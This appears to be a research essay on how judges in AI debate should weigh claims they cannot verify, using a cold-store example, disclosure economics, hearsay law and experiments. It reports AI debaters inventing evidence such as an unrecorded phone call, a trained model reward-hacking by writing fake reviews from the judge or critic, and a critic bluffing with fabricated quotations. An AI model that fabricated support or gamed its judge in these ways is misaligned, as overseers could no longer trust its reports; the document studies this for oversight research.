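If senders can withhold but not lie, the result is almost the reverse. Milgrom describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. He can conceal any of the data but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. In every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to any report, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford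 Grossman.

Suppose the temperature log still existed and the judge knew the agent had it. The peak reading was 2, 6, 10 or 14 degrees, all equally likely, and the agent wants the judge to believe that the store was warm. If no agent ever showed the log, the judge would assume the average, 8 degrees. An agent with a reading of 10 or 14 would do better by showing it. The judge would then know that an agent who withheld the log had a reading of 2 or 6, which average 4, so an agent with a reading of 6 would show it too. The judge would therefore conclude that any agent who still withheld the log had a reading of 2. Economists call this unravelling.

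The buyer or judge ends up extremely sceptical, assuming that whatever the other party holds back is as bad for its case as it could be. This scepticism does not harm a truthful party that can show everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, much as a judge can follow only so many statements in a debate. The salesman then reports the few that most help his case, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those.

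An opponent with the same evidence can supply some of what the other side withholds. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, explain that if both sides are known to have all the checkable evidence, and it is easy to produce, the side that each piece helps will produce it. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker cannot generally rely on this competition between the parties, while a sophisticated, well-informed one may not need it.

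### When nobody knows what a party knows

Unravelling depends on the judge knowing that the agent has the log. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom calls an extreme assumption. It is false in the cold store, where the judge can't tell whether an agent that produces no log is hiding a cold reading or the system has overwritten the file.

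Suppose the log survives half the time, regardless of the reading, and only the agent knows whether it did. Agents whose logs survive still show readings of 10 or 14, but they now hide readings of 2 or 6, and the judge can't distinguish them from agents that lost their logs. On nights when the judge sees no log, the store reached 6.7 degrees on average, so an agent with a reading of 6 does better by hiding it. Two thirds of the agents that show no log have really lost it, but the judge can't tell which, so an honest agent that lost a reading of 14 gets the same treatment as one hiding a reading of 2. The judge would be wrong to assume the worst, and also wrong to treat the missing log as neutral and assume 8 degrees.

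Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studies this problem in a setting close to a debate. An arbitrator must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff, relying on what the two interested parties submit. The arbitrator can verify their submissions, but not how much each party knows, so the unravelling argument "has no force". In some equilibria, the arbitrator can still follow a simple rule, which is to decide as if it held particular probabilities about the facts of the dispute. Those probabilities depend on how well informed each party is likely to be, so the rule should change if that does.

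The cold store example shows how this can produce a burden of proof. Suppose neither debater has produced any evidence. The agent would have had proof with probability *a* if the food were spoilt, and the second debater would have had proof with probability *b* if it were sound. The likelihood ratio of their silence, for spoilt against sound food, is then (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*).

If the agent runs the store and would have proof 80% of the time, and its opponent only 30%, the ratio is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. The chance of spoilage falls from 10% to about 3%, so in effect the agent has to prove its case. If instead the agent would have proof only 10% of the time, and the opponent has its own probes in the shipment and would have proof 90% of the time, the ratio is 9. The chance of spoilage then rises to 50%, and the judge should destroy the food unless the opponent proves it is sound. In both cases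 the burden falls on the side that would probably have had the evidence if it were right.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who listens to two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. The paper argues that listening to the parties is strictly better, even if the lone arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. By placing the burden of proof well, the arbitrator who listens can learn something even from contests that look inconclusive.

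A burden of proof can also change what evidence the parties produce. Demougin and Fluet describe a patient who has limited evidence of a doctor's negligence and a doctor who may have better records. If the court presumes negligence on the patient's evidence, a doctor with helpful records will produce them, so a doctor who produces nothing was probably negligent. If the court makes no such presumption, the doctor has no reason to pay to produce records, and their absence means little. Under either approach, the court's inference is correct once the parties expect it. Demougin and Fluet want the rule that best encourages people to take care, and they suggest that the law can direct courts to the better outcome by stating who bears the burden. An active judge can instead announce during the case how they will rule if no more evidence arrives. A judge in an AI debate could easily do the same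 while the debaters still have time to look for backups.

But this reasoning applies to evidence that a party can withhold but not fake. That includes the missing log, because the file once existed. The reasoning is little help with the phone call. If nobody records such calls, the agent would have no proof whether or not the call took place, so the lack of proof is not evidence either way. The agent could also have made up its account, whereas the parties in Shin's model cannot fabricate evidence. The model is more useful for the prior question of whether the agent could have created proof of the call.

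### Claims that someone can partly check

Many claims can be verified only in part. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Endogenous Information* (Escudé, 2019) gives the example of a partisan journalist investigating a politician. She may have documents or camera footage to publish, but she may also have witnessed something she couldn't record. What she knows limits which statements she can make, but each statement is only partial proof because she could have made it under more than one set of facts.

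In the cold store, phone records of the manager's 2 a.m. call would be partial proof in the same way. Suppose the manager phones on 95% of nights when the food spoils and on 20% of other nights, and a dishonest agent now reports a warning whenever there is a call on record. Honest agents behave as before. With half the agents dishonest, the ratio for the claim and the record together is 7.4, compared with 1.8 for the claim alone. If every agent were dishonest, the ratio would fall to 4.75 (0.95/0.2) but no lower, because the call itself is a sign of trouble.

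That floor exists only if the agent cannot create the record itself. If the agent could ring the manager on any pretext and then cite the call, it would have a record every night, sound or spoilt, and the ratio would return to 1 if every agent were dishonest. The judge should therefore check who placed the call.

When a party receives information without choosing what to find out, as the agent did with the manager's call, and can prove only part of what it knows, it may not reveal everything, and parties with different information can make the same statement. Escudé shows that this changes when an expert secretly chooses what to find out. In any equilibrium where the expert influences the decision, it reveals everything it has learnt, and the decision-maker reads each statement as the worst news consistent with it. The expert also never learns more than it can prove, because it expects to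 be read this sceptically.

In Escudé's model, the decision-maker does best when the expert can prove only that the facts fully favour its case. The decision-maker assumes the worst unless it sees that proof, so the expert investigates fully to have the best chance of finding it. An agent facing such a decision-maker would have good reason to use a camera that saves its pictures. But the result assumes that investigating is free and that proof is available whenever the facts are favourable. The cold-store agent couldn't make its camera save anything, so this decision-maker would turn it down however carefully it had looked.

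### A laboratory test

Lizzeri, Fréchette and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested much of this theory on 384 New York University undergraduates. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue. A sender learnt the ball's colour and sent a message to a receiver, who then guessed the colour. The receiver earned $2 for a correct guess, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Like the cold-store agent, the sender wanted the same verdict whatever the truth.

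In half the sessions the messages were unverifiable, and the sender could say "red" or "blue" whatever the ball's colour, or send a blank. In the others the software blocked false messages, so the sender could only tell the truth or send a blank. The experiment also varied how far senders could commit to a plan. Before seeing the ball, each sender announced one, such as "always say red if it is red, and say red half the time if it is blue". After seeing the ball, the sender could secretly change the plan, but the announced plan still applied with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session.

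The students played 25 paid rounds, and the software matched them with new partners after each round. Lizzeri and colleagues measured how much information the senders gave, using the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly rational receiver would have made. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless for guessing, and 1 means they revealed the colour every time. The figures come from the last ten rounds, when the students had had time to learn the game.

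| Chance that the announced plan applied | Verifiable: predicted | Verifiable: observed | Unverifiable: predicted | Unverifiable: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The sessions with 20% commitment are the closest to the phone call, because an agent in a debate can usually say what it likes once it knows the facts. The theory's predictions held up very well in those sessions. Senders revealed nearly everything when false messages were blocked, but their messages were no help to a rational guesser when false messages were allowed.

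The unverifiable messages in those sessions did carry some information. They would have led a rational receiver to put the chance of red at 41% on average when the ball was red and 30% when it was blue. But the receiver needed to reach 50% before guessing red, so a claim can be informative and still too weak to change the decision. Moving from the starting chance of one third to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 2, close to the 1.8 that the cold-store judge needs.

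If a sender is bound to a reporting rule it chose in advance, theory predicts that even its unverifiable messages will be informative. In a game where a third of the balls are red and the sender wants the receiver to guess red, the sender's best plan is to say "red" for every red ball and for half the blue ones. A ball reported as red is then equally likely to be either colour, which is just enough to persuade a rational receiver to guess red. The receiver gains nothing, since following the messages and always guessing blue are both right two thirds of the time. A debater that could fix its reporting habits in advance would have the same incentive to lie as often as it could while still persuading the judge. So even if a judge knew exactly how often an agent lied, the agent's claims might be no use.

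The students departed from theory most when commitment was strong. With full commitment, verifiable and unverifiable messages should have been equally informative, but the correlation was 0.77 for verifiable messages and 0.34 for unverifiable ones. Lizzeri and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness". Some senders announced the plan they would have used if nothing bound them to it. With 80% commitment and unverifiable messages, about 30% of the observed strategies were to say "red" whatever the ball's color, both before and after seeing it. Such a plan persuades nobody, because the receiver can see it. The experiment could not show why people did this. Lying aversion cannot explain the gap, because it would have made unverifiable messages more informative than predicted, and they were less informative.

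With full commitment, the correlation between the colour and the receivers' guesses was 0.22 for unverifiable messages and 0.68 for verifiable ones, both lower than rational receivers would have achieved. Lizzeri and colleagues review earlier experiments in which senders of unverifiable messages often revealed more than theory predicts and receivers trusted them too much. When the messages were verifiable, receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing, so senders disclosed less. Field studies of food labels and restaurant hygiene grades have also found that disclosure is incomplete.

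Students playing for $2 a round may be more honest than an AI system trained on thousands of verdicts, or less honest than one trained specifically not to lie. The game also had no second debater to question the sender.

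## Discounting or ignoring the claim

Discounting means giving an unverifiable claim less weight than a checked one, or no weight at all. For example, if a debater can invent a phone call as easily as report a real one, a judge can stop rewarding claims about phone calls. This requires no further evidence and no extra work from the debaters, but it treats true and false unverifiable claims the same way.

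### Three versions of the rule

Under the strictest version, *no credit*, the judge decides as if nobody had made the claim. The claim gets a likelihood ratio of 1, so the cold-store judge still puts the chance of spoilage at 10% after hearing about the manager's call.

Giving a claim no credit is different from counting it against the agent. However many agents lie, a report of a warning is at least as likely when the food is spoilt as when it is sound. So a judge who thinks "it would say that" and lowers the estimated probability that the food is spoilt to 5% is making a mistake. But if the events described would normally have left a record the agent could produce, the missing record does count against the claim.

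A judge who gives the agent's claim no credit falls back on the starting estimate, which can favour either selling the food or destroying it. If the starting chance of spoilage were 20%, because of a heatwave and an old compressor, the expected loss would be $40,000 from selling and $32,000 from destroying. The judge would then destroy the food even without the agent's claim.

The rule should cover only claims that help the debater making them. If the agent arguing for destruction admits that the manager never mentioned the door, the judge should believe it, because the admission does not help the agent's case.

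A milder version, *reduced weight*, gives the claim a likelihood ratio between 1 and 18, the ratio it would have if every agent were honest. When the claim is the only evidence, the decision depends only on whether that ratio reaches 1.8, the threshold for destroying the food.

The weight given to the claim matters more when there is other evidence. Suppose a technician finds a worn door seal, which is 1.5 times as likely if the food is spoilt as if it is sound. On its own, that is too weak to justify destroying the food. If the judge thinks that 74% of agents would report a warning whatever they had heard, the agent's claim has a ratio of about 1.3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their combined ratio is 1.5 × 1.3, or 1.95, which is enough to justify destroying the food.

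Giving a doubtful claim reduced weight lets it settle a close case. But if the verdict is used as the training reward, this favours agents that report a warning whether or not there was one. As these agents become more common, the weight given to such claims falls to zero.

The remaining version, *credit if undisputed*, has the judge accept a claim unless the opponent disputes it. Human judges may already do something like this. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. In 154 debates, two people defended rival answers. In 96 "consultancies", one person argued for an answer that had an even chance of being right. In both formats, speakers could show the judge short passages that software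 certified as genuine.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, even though the lone consultants quoted more of the story per round. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need fewer quotations than consultants, whose claims have little credibility on their own. The experiment did not test this hypothesis separately.

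The hypothesis depends on both debaters having read the story. In the cold store, the second debater didn't hear the call, so it has no grounds for accepting or denying the claim. If it disputes only what it knows to be false, every invented call will be accepted, but if it disputes everything that hurts its case, no call will count and the rule will have the same effect as giving no credit. A debater trained to win will dispute everything unless it is penalized for groundless disputes, and nobody can show that a dispute about this call is groundless.

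### What no credit costs in the cold store

After a truthful warning, the chance of spoilage is two thirds. Selling then loses about $133,000 on average (two thirds of $200,000), while destroying loses about $13,000 (a third of $40,000). A judge who ignores the warning sells, and so loses $120,000 more on average than by destroying each time an honest agent gives a warning.

Honest agents hear a warning on 13.5% of nights, so if every agent is honest, giving the claim no credit costs $16,200 a night, averaged over all nights. The cost falls as dishonest agents become more common, because more of the reports that the judge ignores are worthless. It is $12,980 a night if one agent in ten is dishonest, $9,760 if one in five is, and only $100 if half are. If all of them are dishonest, ignoring the claim saves $16,000 a night.

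An honest agent whose only evidence is the call loses every such debate, although it is right about the food in two thirds of them. In return, the judge removes the incentive to lie, because an agent that reports a warning every night now wins no more often than one that never does.

Whether the rule is worth its cost depends on why the honest agents are honest. If training would otherwise push the share of liars past one half, the judge would soon have to ignore the claim anyway, so adopting the rule early loses little. If the agents would stay honest whatever the judge did, the rule costs $16,200 a night and prevents no lies.

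The cost also depends on how often an honest agent can get better evidence than its own word. If the agent could persuade the manager to send a text message on four out of five nights with a warning, giving the agent's word no credit would cost only $3,240 a night, because the judge would accept the message.

### Checked and unchecked quotations

The best-known experiment with a judge who is supposed to trust only checked statements is now mainly of historical interest, because AI models have improved a lot since then. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question as Michael and colleagues, but with AI debaters. Two copies of a model read a short science-fiction story, and each defended one of two answers for three rounds, in arguments of up to 150 words. The judge, a person or another AI model, had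 not read the story.

The debaters marked their quotations, and a program compared each one with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labelled the quotation verified if it found an exact match and unverified if it didn't. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations, but the debaters could still make whatever arguments they liked around the quotations.

| Help the judge received | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
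|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One AI consultant, right half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The AI figures are for the strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which scored about 92% when it could read the story itself. Debate also led to more accurate judgments as the debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. More persuasive lone consultants, however, made the judge less accurate.

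Khan and colleagues then varied what the debaters could submit. When debaters could make arguments but had no quotation system, the AI judge was less accurate, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they could submit only quotations, the judge was much more accurate than when they could submit both quotations and arguments. Quotation-only debates come close to a no-credit rule that the judge cannot break, since they contain no unsupported claims to believe. They worked well because the stories usually contained a passage that supported the right answer.

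An AI judge did not automatically discount unverified quotations in debates that also contained verified ones. Khan and colleagues took finished debates on 150 questions and changed the labels on quotations without changing the words. In some debates, they relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified. With the first, lenient instructions, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they altered, so it evidently gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones.

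They then wrote stricter instructions, which explained the labels and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. With these instructions, the judge became more accurate when the wrong side's quotations carried the unverified label, and less accurate when the right side's did. Discounting therefore hurt the honest debater, which lost more often because of the label even though its quotations were genuine and its answer was correct.

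The "unverified" label gave the experiment's judge information that the cold-store judge doesn't have. It meant that the program had searched the story and found no match, which is good evidence that the debater had invented or garbled the quotation. A debater with a genuine quotation could always get it verified by copying it exactly, but an honest agent that took an unrecorded call has no similar way to get its claim verified.

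A closer parallel is a fact about the story that no single passage states. Human judges in the final experiment chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read each of these debates to find the causes of the error, and a debate could have more than one. The right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of these debates (about 3% of all debates) and was only implicit in the text in 14% (about 2% of all debates).

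The most common cause, present in 67% of the mistaken debates, was that the honest debater chose its quotations badly. A more skilful debater would do this less often, but still could not quote a passage that the text doesn't contain. This problem is probably larger outside the experiment, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that careful readers had all answered correctly and had rated as clear. Questions about an agent's duties are unlikely to have been screened in this way.

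Khan and colleagues write that without the checker, a dishonest debater "could simply create an alternative narrative in which their answer is correct", and the judge could not find out. The cold-store judge likewise has no way to check any of the agent's three grounds.

Later studies also find that debate helps human judges, though usually by less. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to assess disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI adviser left it slightly lower, at 60.0%. The debaters had reference sources to cite. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate also helped people, but its effect on AI judges varied by model. These results concern debate as a whole, so they provide little evidence about how well judges discount particular claims.

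### A rule against unproved results

Debate training now uses a form of no credit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both Alice, who solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker Gemini model then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob received the rest.

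Under the judge's instructions, Alice could use standard undergraduate facts without proof. The judge was to mark her solution incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem, a research paper or a published competition solution without proving the result in full. The instructions warned that Alice might cite results that do not exist.

This is harsher than ignoring the citation, because Alice can lose even if the theorem is real and her answer is right. But she can avoid the penalty by writing out the proof, and her solution had no word limit, so the rule mostly means more work for an honest solver. In the cold store case, the agent would lose the debate under this rule, because there is no proof of the call to write out.

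Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a version in which the judge saw only Alice's solution. Without Bob, Alice learnt to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or Bob.

In one example, the problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left over after lunch. Alice assumed without justification that the last letter to arrive would be the first one typed. She added a review in which an imaginary Bob checked her steps and found no flaws. The judge accepted her wrong answer. An agent that invents a phone call similarly claims support from someone who never gave it.

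With a real Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and then held up instead of declining. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training with the answer key.

The experiment could not show what the rule against unproved outside results contributed, because the judge had the same rule with and without Bob. It does show that such a rule is not enough by itself, because the judge without Bob still came to accept other kinds of unjustified claims and assumptions. When Bob was present, he had a reason to point them out.

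Bob's behaviour is also a problem for the rule of crediting a claim only if it is undisputed. His usual instructions were to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, because his reward depended on Alice losing. A debater trained this way would dispute almost every claim, so a judge who accepted only undisputed claims would accept very few.

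In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob then often bluffed when disputing Alice's solution, for instance by making up quotations from it, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable. However, the judge could reread her solution, and it would have no such record for checking a false account of an unrecorded call.

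### The hearsay rule

The law's best-known rule for ignoring claims is the rule against hearsay. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. If the cold-store agent were a witness and repeated the manager's remark to prove that the door had stood open, the remark would be hearsay. It would not be hearsay if the agent repeated it only to explain why the agent had gone to look at the store.

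The main objection to hearsay is that nobody can question the person who made the statement. A witness who repeats a remark usually can't say whether the original speaker saw clearly, remembered correctly, chose the right words or told the truth. The original speaker was generally not under oath, and the jury had no chance to watch them speak. Excluding hearsay also gives the parties a reason to bring the original speaker to court.

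The hearsay rule excludes much less than a rule giving no credit to uncheckable claims would. The agent says it saw the frost firsthand before it thawed, so that claim is not hearsay. A court would let a witness describe the frost even if no picture existed, and the other side could then attack the description. A separate rule normally requires a party to produce an original document to prove its contents. But courts accept other evidence if the original has been lost or destroyed, unless the party offering that evidence destroyed the original in bad faith. A witness who read the temperature log before it was overwritten could therefore testify about its contents.

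Courts can admit testimony that nobody can check. They rely on the threat of prosecution for perjury and on questioning by the other side, and in criminal cases the accused has a right to confront witnesses. A judge in an AI debate who lacks such safeguards has more reason to be strict.

Some exceptions to the hearsay rule apply whether or not the original speaker is available. Courts admit routine business records, partly because businesses rely on them to be accurate. They also admit a description given during an event or immediately afterwards, since the speaker had little time to forget or make something up. If the manager had said "I'm standing here and the door is wide open", that exception might apply.

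Other hearsay exceptions apply only when the speaker is unavailable, for example because they have died, forgotten the matter or are beyond the court's reach. The statement must also belong to a recognised class, such as earlier testimony that the other side had a chance to question, a statement about the cause of the speaker's death made when they believed they were about to die, or a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. The manager's statement "The door was open" would probably not qualify as damaging, but "I left the door open" might, because it could make the manager liable for the food. A side that deliberately keeps a witness away can lose its right to object to the witness's earlier statements.

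These exceptions would be of little help to the judge in the cold-store case because they address whether the manager is reliable, and the more pressing doubt is whether the agent is. If the judge accepted only damaging admissions, a dishonest agent would report that the manager had confessed. The exceptions become useful once something other than the agent's word establishes what the manager said.

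Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, English civil courts no longer exclude evidence for being hearsay but decide how much weight to give it. The factors the Act lists for this decision include whether the party could reasonably have called the original speaker as a witness, whether the statement was made at the time of the events, and whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent the facts.

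A judge in an AI debate could ask the same questions. The cold-store agent does well on the first two, since nobody can reach the manager in time and the call came on the night in question. It does badly on the third, because the agent wins only if the judge believes its claim. But in English civil trials, a professional judge, not a jury, usually decides how much weight to give the evidence. One traditional argument for excluding hearsay altogether is that jurors would give it too much weight.

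### Whether judges can ignore what they have heard

When jurors hear something they should not have, the usual remedy is an instruction to disregard it. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants in all. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively remove the influence. Appeal courts nonetheless continue to treat the instruction as a sufficient safeguard, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*

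Jurors are better at ignoring evidence when they can see a good reason to. *Effective?* (2019), a blog post about juries, quotes a 1997 study in which jurors disregarded evidence that the judge had excluded because it was not credible, but not evidence excluded on a legal technicality. This is mildly encouraging, because the reason for ignoring an unverifiable claim is also doubt about whether it is true. A human judge who understands how easily an agent could invent a call may find it easier to disregard the call than one who has only been given a rule to do so.

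Whether people can ignore a claim also depends on its content. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral, but unusual evidence still pushed them towards conviction. Unlike an honest agent, which has to report the call it received, a dishonest agent can choose how unusual to make its story. An objection can also make testimony seem more important by suggesting to jurors that the lawyer is worried about it, as *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* points out. The second debater may therefore draw attention to the call by complaining about it.

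AI judges also have trouble disregarding information they have been given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews several recent experiments. In one, AI judges that saw earlier scores for the work they were marking gave scores closer to those, and telling them to disregard the earlier scores did not remove the effect. In another, AI systems checking code missed more problems after receiving false assurances, and further instructions did not reliably fix this. But judges often ignored a reference answer that was wrong, so the effect depends on the task and on the form the information takes.

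The paper's experiments concerned whether documents were still current. Judges caught fewer problems when the material included a line stating only that no replacement was on record. The line was true, but it did not establish that the document was current. A judge could make the same kind of mistake if an agent truthfully says that the cold store has no record of the door being closed that night, but the door has no sensor.

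A source's label alone can also affect an AI judge. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges most preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert, followed by those labelled as human, AI and unknown. The cold-store agent attributes its warning to a human manager who knows the building. A judge with this bias might give that warning more weight than the agent's own observation of the frost, even though it has only the agent's word for both.

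The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate could shift a false belief that an AI judge already held, though it did not ask judges to ignore anything. The researchers put the belief in the model's instructions and then showed the model a debate on a related question. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. The models may have been obeying their instructions, but the results suggest that once a weaker AI judge has accepted a false claim, the opponent's arguments may not undo that belief.

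Using several human judges may help, provided they vote independently. In the same study, with majority voting, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Discussing the debate in groups added nothing to what people had gained from reading it. A vote can outweigh a few judges who fail to ignore the agent's story, but in a discussion those judges may bring it up again. Among AI judges, requiring three copies of the same model to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%.

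If the cold-store judge tries to give the call no credit but is still swayed by it 5% of the time, an agent that reports a warning every night wins on 5% of nights, and an honest one on only about 0.7%. Imperfect discounting makes both agents win less often, but training still favours the one that reports a warning every night.

A more dependable approach is to keep the claim from the judge. Courts try to settle disputes over admissibility without the jury present. In an AI debate, a program or a separate model could remove unverifiable claims from the transcript before the judge reads it, much as Khan and colleagues' quotation-only debates included only passages from the story. The filter would have to distinguish claims that nobody can check from those that nobody has checked yet, and send the second kind to someone who can check them. In the cold store example, it would remove all three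 of the agent's grounds, and the judge would sell the food without hearing about the call.

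## Presuming against the action

A judge who does not count the phone call as evidence must rely on the starting estimate, which in a heatwave might support destroying the food anyway. Under a presumption against the action, the default stands unless the side proposing the action meets the standard of proof. The cold-store agent proposes destroying the shipment, so the default is to sell it.

### How the presumption differs from discounting

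Discounting sets the weight of one claim, while a presumption sets how strong the agent's whole case must be, and therefore who loses if the judge is still in doubt at the end. A judge can apply either rule without the other, and the two rules can lead to opposite decisions.

Suppose a technician finds that ice in the boxes has melted and refrozen, which is 20 times as likely if the food is spoilt as if it is sound. This raises the chance of spoilage from 10% to 69%. Selling the food would then lose about $138,000 on average, and destroying it about $12,000. A judge who gives the agent's word no credit, but has no presumption against destroying the food, would therefore destroy it. A judge who requires 90% certainty that the food is spoilt would sell it, even though nobody disputes what the technician found.

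A presumption does not make the judge more sceptical of the phone call itself. If a heatwave had raised the starting chance to 40%, and the judge thought every agent honest, the call would raise it to 92%. The judge would then destroy the food on the agent's word alone, even under the 90% standard.

### Deriving the standard from the costs of error

How high the standard should be depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *A* be the loss from taking the action when it is wrong, and *B* the loss from refusing it when it is right. If *p* is the chance that the action is right, taking it loses *A* × (1 − *p*) on average, and refusing it loses *B* × *p*. These losses are equal when:

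*p* = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

In the cold store, that is $40,000 / $240,000, or 1/6, the threshold the judge has used so far. Only the ratio of the losses matters. If both were ten times as large, the threshold would still be 1/6, so high stakes alone do not justify a stricter standard. Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials, where lawyers often justify proof beyond a reasonable doubt by the seriousness of a conviction. He compares courts with doctors, who require different probabilities of disease for different treatments. A vitamin with almost no side effects may be worth taking for a small chance of benefit, while an expensive and risky procedure makes sense only if the patient almost certainly needs it.

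The next table shows what would justify some common standards in the cold store, and whether the phone call could meet them.

| Standard for destroying the food | Cost of wrongly destroying that would justify it | Likelihood ratio needed | Can the phone call meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | One fifth of the cost of wrongly selling | 1.8 | Yes, if at most 50.3% of agents are dishonest |
| 50% | The same as wrongly selling | 9 | Yes, if at most 5.3% are |
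| 75% | 3 times as much | 27 | No |
| 90% | 9 times as much | 81 | No |
| 95% | 19 times as much | 171 | No |

A 90% standard requires the agent to move the odds of spoilage from 1:9 to 9:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 81. The phone call has a ratio of at most 18, even if every agent is honest, and that raises the chance of spoilage to only 67%. So no honest agent can meet the standard with the call alone. The agent's three grounds together could reach 81, but only if fewer than about 0.9% of agents were dishonest.

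To justify that standard, wrongly destroying the food would have to cost $1.8 million. A judge might still adopt the standard to remove the reward for inventing calls. When the call is the only evidence, this has the same effect as giving the call no credit, and it costs the same $16,200 a night if every agent is honest. But the high standard also defeats agents who have good evidence that anyone can check, such as the technician's ice. Discounting the call deters invented calls without defeating those agents.

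### Choosing the default

Selling the food is also an act, since someone has to load the lorry and people will eat what it carries. This is easy to overlook because the judge only declines to act, which can make a presumption look like simple caution.

Suppose the judge uses a 95% standard and neither debater has any evidence. If selling is the default, the agent has to show a 95% chance that the food is spoilt. It can't, so the judge sells, for an average loss of $20,000. If the second debater had opened by proposing a sale, destruction would be the default. That debater would have to show a 95% chance that the food is sound, and the starting estimate is only 90%. The judge would destroy the same food every night, for an average loss of $36,000, only because a different debater made the proposal.

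This problem disappears if the judge sets the standard by how bad each kind of error would be. Destroying the food only if the chance that it is spoilt is at least 1/6 is the same as selling it only if the chance that it is sound is above 5/6. For decisions about future conduct, Kaplow likewise treats the choice of default as irrelevant except in a tie. The law uses both kinds of default. For example, people need the state's permission to drive, but they remain free unless a court commits them to an institution.

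Doing nothing can be the greater harm in public administration too. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), on AI systems that help officials decide benefit claims, describes how deciding without enough evidence can do harm either way: a denial can leave an eligible worker without support, and an approval can create a debt that the agency later collects.

Judges may also favour the default for a less defensible reason. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer a harmful omission to an equally or less harmful act, as when parents refuse a vaccine that is safer than the disease. *OMIT the Action* (2026) tries to measure this bias independently of how the choice is worded. A judge with the bias would sell too often if selling felt like leaving things alone, and a formal presumption could make that mistake seem justified.

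A strict presumption is easier to defend when refusing does little harm. In the offline datacentre that Buhl and colleagues imagine, developers would use the agent's research paper only if it won each of several debates. Suppose there are ten debates and their errors are independent. A sound paper that wins each debate 95% of the time passes all ten 60% of the time, and a false one that wins half the time passes about once in a thousand. Rejecting two sound papers in five is wasteful, but the developers can run the research again. The calculation underestimates how often false papers pass, however, if they rest on something the datacentre's reset has erased. A judge who believes an invented story about a faulty machine in one debate may believe it in all ten, because none of the debates has new evidence.

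### Holding the shipment for a test

The judge may not have to choose between selling and destroying the food straight away. Suppose it can hold the shipment for a laboratory test that is always right and costs $5,000, including the cost of the delay. The judge then makes the correct decision, so the loss is $5,000 whatever the state of the food.

| Chance of spoilage | Average loss from selling | Average loss from destroying | Loss from holding and testing |
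|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | $39,600 | $5,000 |
| 10% | $20,000 | $36,000 | $5,000 |
| 67% | $133,000 | $13,000 | $5,000 |
| 95% | $190,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |

If *p* is the chance of spoilage, holding is better than selling when $200,000 × *p* is more than $5,000, which means *p* is above 2.5%. Holding is better than destroying when $40,000 × (1 − *p*) is more than $5,000, which means *p* is below 87.5%. The chance of spoilage is 10% if the judge ignores the phone call and 67% if the judge is certain the agent is honest. Holding is best in both cases, so the judge no longer needs to know how many agents lie.

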